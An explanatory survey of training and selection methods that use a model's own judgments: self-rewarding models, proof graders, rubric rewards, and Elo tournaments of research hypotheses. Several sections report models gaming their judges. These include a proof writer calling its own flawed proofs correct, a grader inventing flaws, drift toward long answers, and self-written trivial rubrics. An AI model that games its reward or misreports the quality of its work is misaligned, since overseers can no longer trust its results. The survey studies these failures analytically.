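Developers increasingly use a model's judgments to decide what a model learns or which idea people test first. Some of their systems score each output, and others compare outputs. Reports on these systems show what happens when people act on the judgments. Controlled experiments give stronger evidence about which method is better, because developers change many parts of a system at once, usually measure the results themselves, and seldom publish failures.

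### From a verdict to a reward

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B learn from its own scores. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring. Each round of self-rewarding then had four steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to a new prompt.
2. It scored each answer separately out of 5, adding a point for each criterion the answer met, such as relevance or clarity. It did this three times, and a program averaged the scores.
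3. The program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, or dropped the pair if their scores were equal.
4. Training made the winner more probable relative to the loser.

The last step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(A − B),

where A = β log(π(winner) / π_old(winner)), and B is the same expression for the loser. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_old is the probability before the round, β controls how closely the model stays to its old version, and σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model.

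This formula doesn't include the scores, so answers that scored 5 and 4 have the same effect as answers that scored 5 and 1. The method collects absolute ratings but uses only their order. Comparing the answers could have supplied the same kind of training data without more prompts, because scoring four answers three times each takes 12 prompts, and so does comparing all six pairs in both orders.

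The wording of the scoring prompt greatly affected how often the model's scores matched human rankings. Before any training on scoring examples, they matched on 65.1% of pairs with the point-by-point prompt, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so many of the five-level prompt's failures were probably ties.

### Scoring whole solutions or comparing steps

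Self-rewarding worked poorly for mathematics. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attributed this partly to how hard it is to give a long solution a single score. They had the model propose six possible next steps and compare them in pairs. The steps with the most and fewest wins became a training pair, and the solution continued from the winner. If all six tied, the search went back a step.

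They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math this way and also with Yuan and colleagues' method. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in per cent:

| Model and method | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, scores whole solutions | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, compares steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, scores whole solutions | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
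| 72B, compares steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

The averages exaggerate the difference because they give two very small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, the same weight as the others. For the 72B model, eight more correct answers on those two tests account for about four fifths of the gain from comparing steps, and three fewer account for the whole decline with scoring. On the other four tests, comparing steps gained 1.3 points on average and scoring gained 0.2.

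The experiment also changed two things at once, since one judge scored whole solutions and the other compared single steps. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with people 88% of the time when comparing steps and 32% when scoring solutions, but this test has the same problem. Chance agreement is also higher for comparisons, because a random choice between two steps is right half the time, while a random score out of 5 seldom matches a person's.

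### How a small bias grows

In training, the effect of a judge's steady bias can build up from round to round. Suppose 10% of a model's answers sound very confident, and the judge's bias toward them multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.5 each round. The share of confident answers will be 14% after one round, 46% after five and 87% after ten. This assumes the judge's bias stays the same, which is plausible when training never corrects it.

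*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler case, in which the reward is the log of the probability the model already gives an answer. In the simplest version, each round squares the odds between two answers. If the model starts with 60% on one answer and 40% on the other, the first rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. As with extra votes from one judge, this helps only if the answer that starts out more probable is the better one.

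Yuan and colleagues' model shows a similar drift in length. Over two rounds of self-rewarding, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, while the average length of its answers rose from 1,092 to 2,552. Its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Some decline is unsurprising because the training prompts were largely unrelated to those tests, but the higher win rate clearly didn't mean the model had improved at everything.

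Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. Like GPT-4, they judged the later versions better, so the gain was probably not all due to GPT-4's bias towards long answers. But people can favour length too, and the researchers left open whether the model was learning to exploit its own judge.

Comparing steps also changed the form of the output. On one mathematics test, the 72B model's average step length grew by more than half over three rounds, while the number of steps per solution fell from 8.4 to 5.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge's preferences. Total length hardly changed, so this drift was less of a problem than the drift in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

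### Limiting what the judge can reward

Developers can prevent the worst effects of a judge's bias by letting the judge decide only part of the reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a coding agent on comparisons between those of its own attempts that passed all the software tests. The judge picks the attempt with better debugging and editing. A biased judge can still reward a clumsy way of working, but it can't rank a failing program above a working one.

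During training, the developers regularly compared 200 of the agent's verdicts with those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and later in training it fell somewhat. The agent's performance on coding tasks still improved. The lower agreement could mean that the agent was becoming a worse judge or that its verdicts were moving away from Kimi K2.5's mistakes.

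Creative writing has no such tests. Mahdavi and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, instead judges its own answers against rubrics. It compares the answers in pairs, so the judgement is comparative but uses fixed criteria. Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgement there would carry over to writing.

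Some of Kimi K2's rubrics forbid tricks that might please a judge, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. They also discourage disclaimers and hedging. The developers warn that this may favour confident answers even when the facts are uncertain. A rubric can therefore add a bias, in this case the same one that misled the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments.

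*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model that writes its own rubric could write a few trivial criteria and collect the reward for meeting them. Its training method therefore also rewards answers for meeting a separate reference rubric.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines comparing and scoring. During training, a judge compares pairs of answers to find criteria that the existing rubric lacks, and the expanded rubric then guides the rewards. Models trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher on three benchmarks than models trained with human-written rubrics alone. In Hsee's experiments, people also noticed qualities when comparing options that they had overlooked when they saw only one, which suggests why the method might help.

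### Training a grader for proofs

A model that writes proofs needs to know when a proof is finished, and a comparison can't tell it that. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a grader that gives each proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The grader earned a reward of

1 − |its grade − the expert's grade|,

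so a grade of 0.5 for a proof that the expert had given 0 earned half the maximum.

The grader could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the flaw it described. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the described flaws existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the grader's reward by this checker's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the grader was trained to raise this same rating, so part of the rise could reflect learning to satisfy the checker.

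The next step was to train a proof writer with the grader's verdicts. Left to assess its own proofs, the writer tended to call them correct even when the grader easily found errors. Shao and colleagues had it write a review after each proof and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the review.

The quality of the writer's review of its proof depends on how close its grade is to the grader's and on whether the flaws it describes are real. A writer earns 0 for a worthless proof that it calls correct, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose flaws it describes accurately, and 1 for a correct proof with an accurate review.

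The training algorithm compares each proof's reward with the average for other proofs of the same problem. As in best-of-n, a grader that is equally harsh to all of them therefore does no harm, but if they all get the same grade, the proof-writing model learns nothing from the grades. The absolute grades matter after training, when the model revises a proof until it gives its own work full marks.

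As the writer improved, its errors became harder for people to find. In the last two rounds, a program labelled new proofs by collecting many reviews from the grader and checking whether the flaws they described were real. If none of the described flaws was real, the program labelled the proof correct. A proof with a flaw that the grader always misses would enter the grader's training data labelled correct. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' verdicts in quality checks.

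Human experts also graded the finished system's best proofs. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that the grader can guide a search to correct proofs, although the search was large, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 reviews of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision.

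Shao and colleagues also report that DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. That result is less convincing because they used their own grader, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained using that grader's verdicts.

Mahdavi and colleagues found a case where training improved a grader's results without clearly improving its mathematical judgment. They trained a Qwen3 model on proofs that experts had marked. On a separate set of proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They then tested the grader on an equal number of right and wrong solutions to problems with numerical answers. The share of accepted solutions that were right rose only from 60% to 63%, within the normal variation between runs, and the grader accepted 17% of the right solutions, down from 67%. They suspect that it had mainly learned to be stricter and to notice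 faults of style, such as missing justifications.

### Brackets and false theorems

The selection experiments with proofs used true statements, but users can also ask a model to prove something false. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) altered 501 competition problems to make their claims plausible but wrong. A good answer points out the error instead of presenting a "proof". GPT-5-mini classified the answers, giving five verdicts on each, a method that had matched human labels on 95% of 240 responses.

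Qwen3-4B tried to prove the user's false claim 55.5% of the time. When it wrote four answers and chose one in a knockout tournament, the rate fell only to 50.2%. For Qwen3-235B, it fell from 64.9% to 56.5%. Petrov and colleagues conclude that the judges often preferred a false proof to a truthful answer. The judge also reads the claim, so it may treat an answer that disputes it as a failure to do the task.

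Checking and revising a single answer worked better for Qwen3-4B, lowering the rate to 43.1% with similar computation. A perfect judge choosing among the four answers could have achieved about the same rate, so the knockout achieved less than half of the possible gain. For the larger model, the knockout did slightly better than revision. Revision can also produce a new answer, so the Qwen3-4B result doesn't show that judging one answer at a time is more accurate.

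### Tournaments of research ideas

Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, proposes scientific hypotheses and ranks them by tournament. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the kind of rating used in chess. After a comparison, the rating changes to

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result),

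where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result comes from the gap between the two ratings, and K sets the size of the change. With K = 32, a win between equally rated hypotheses moves 16 points from the loser to the winner. As in a Bradley–Terry fit, beating a stronger opponent counts for more. The system can add new hypotheses at any time without comparing them with all the old ones.

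Across 203 research goals, hypotheses that Co-Scientist produced later had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues treat this as a sign of improving quality, but Elo ratings only summarize the judge's choices. If the system learns from the tournament which hypotheses the judge tends to choose, ratings can rise even if the hypotheses are no more likely to be true. Instructing the judge to hold a scientific debate before choosing reduced its position bias, one source of error in the ratings.

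In a separate check, human experts who didn't know which AI system had written each hypothesis rated Co-Scientist's highest for novelty and impact, but they covered only 11 research goals. In the laboratory, some of the drugs it had proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells at doses that doctors could realistically use. It also proposed treatment targets for liver fibrosis that were supported by experiments on miniature lab-grown livers. Scientists worked with the system on these projects, so the successes can't be credited to the tournament alone. To test the ranking itself, researchers would also need to take low-ranked hypotheses to the laboratory and see whether they failed more often.

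*CytoCoScientist* (2026) uses the tournament only to choose which biological hypotheses to test first. A model compares hypotheses in pairs for scientific quality, novelty and other criteria, and the four with the highest Elo ratings in each round are tested against patient data. The system records what each hypothesis predicts before it analyses the data, and its developers separately list the predictions whose effects ran in the opposite direction.
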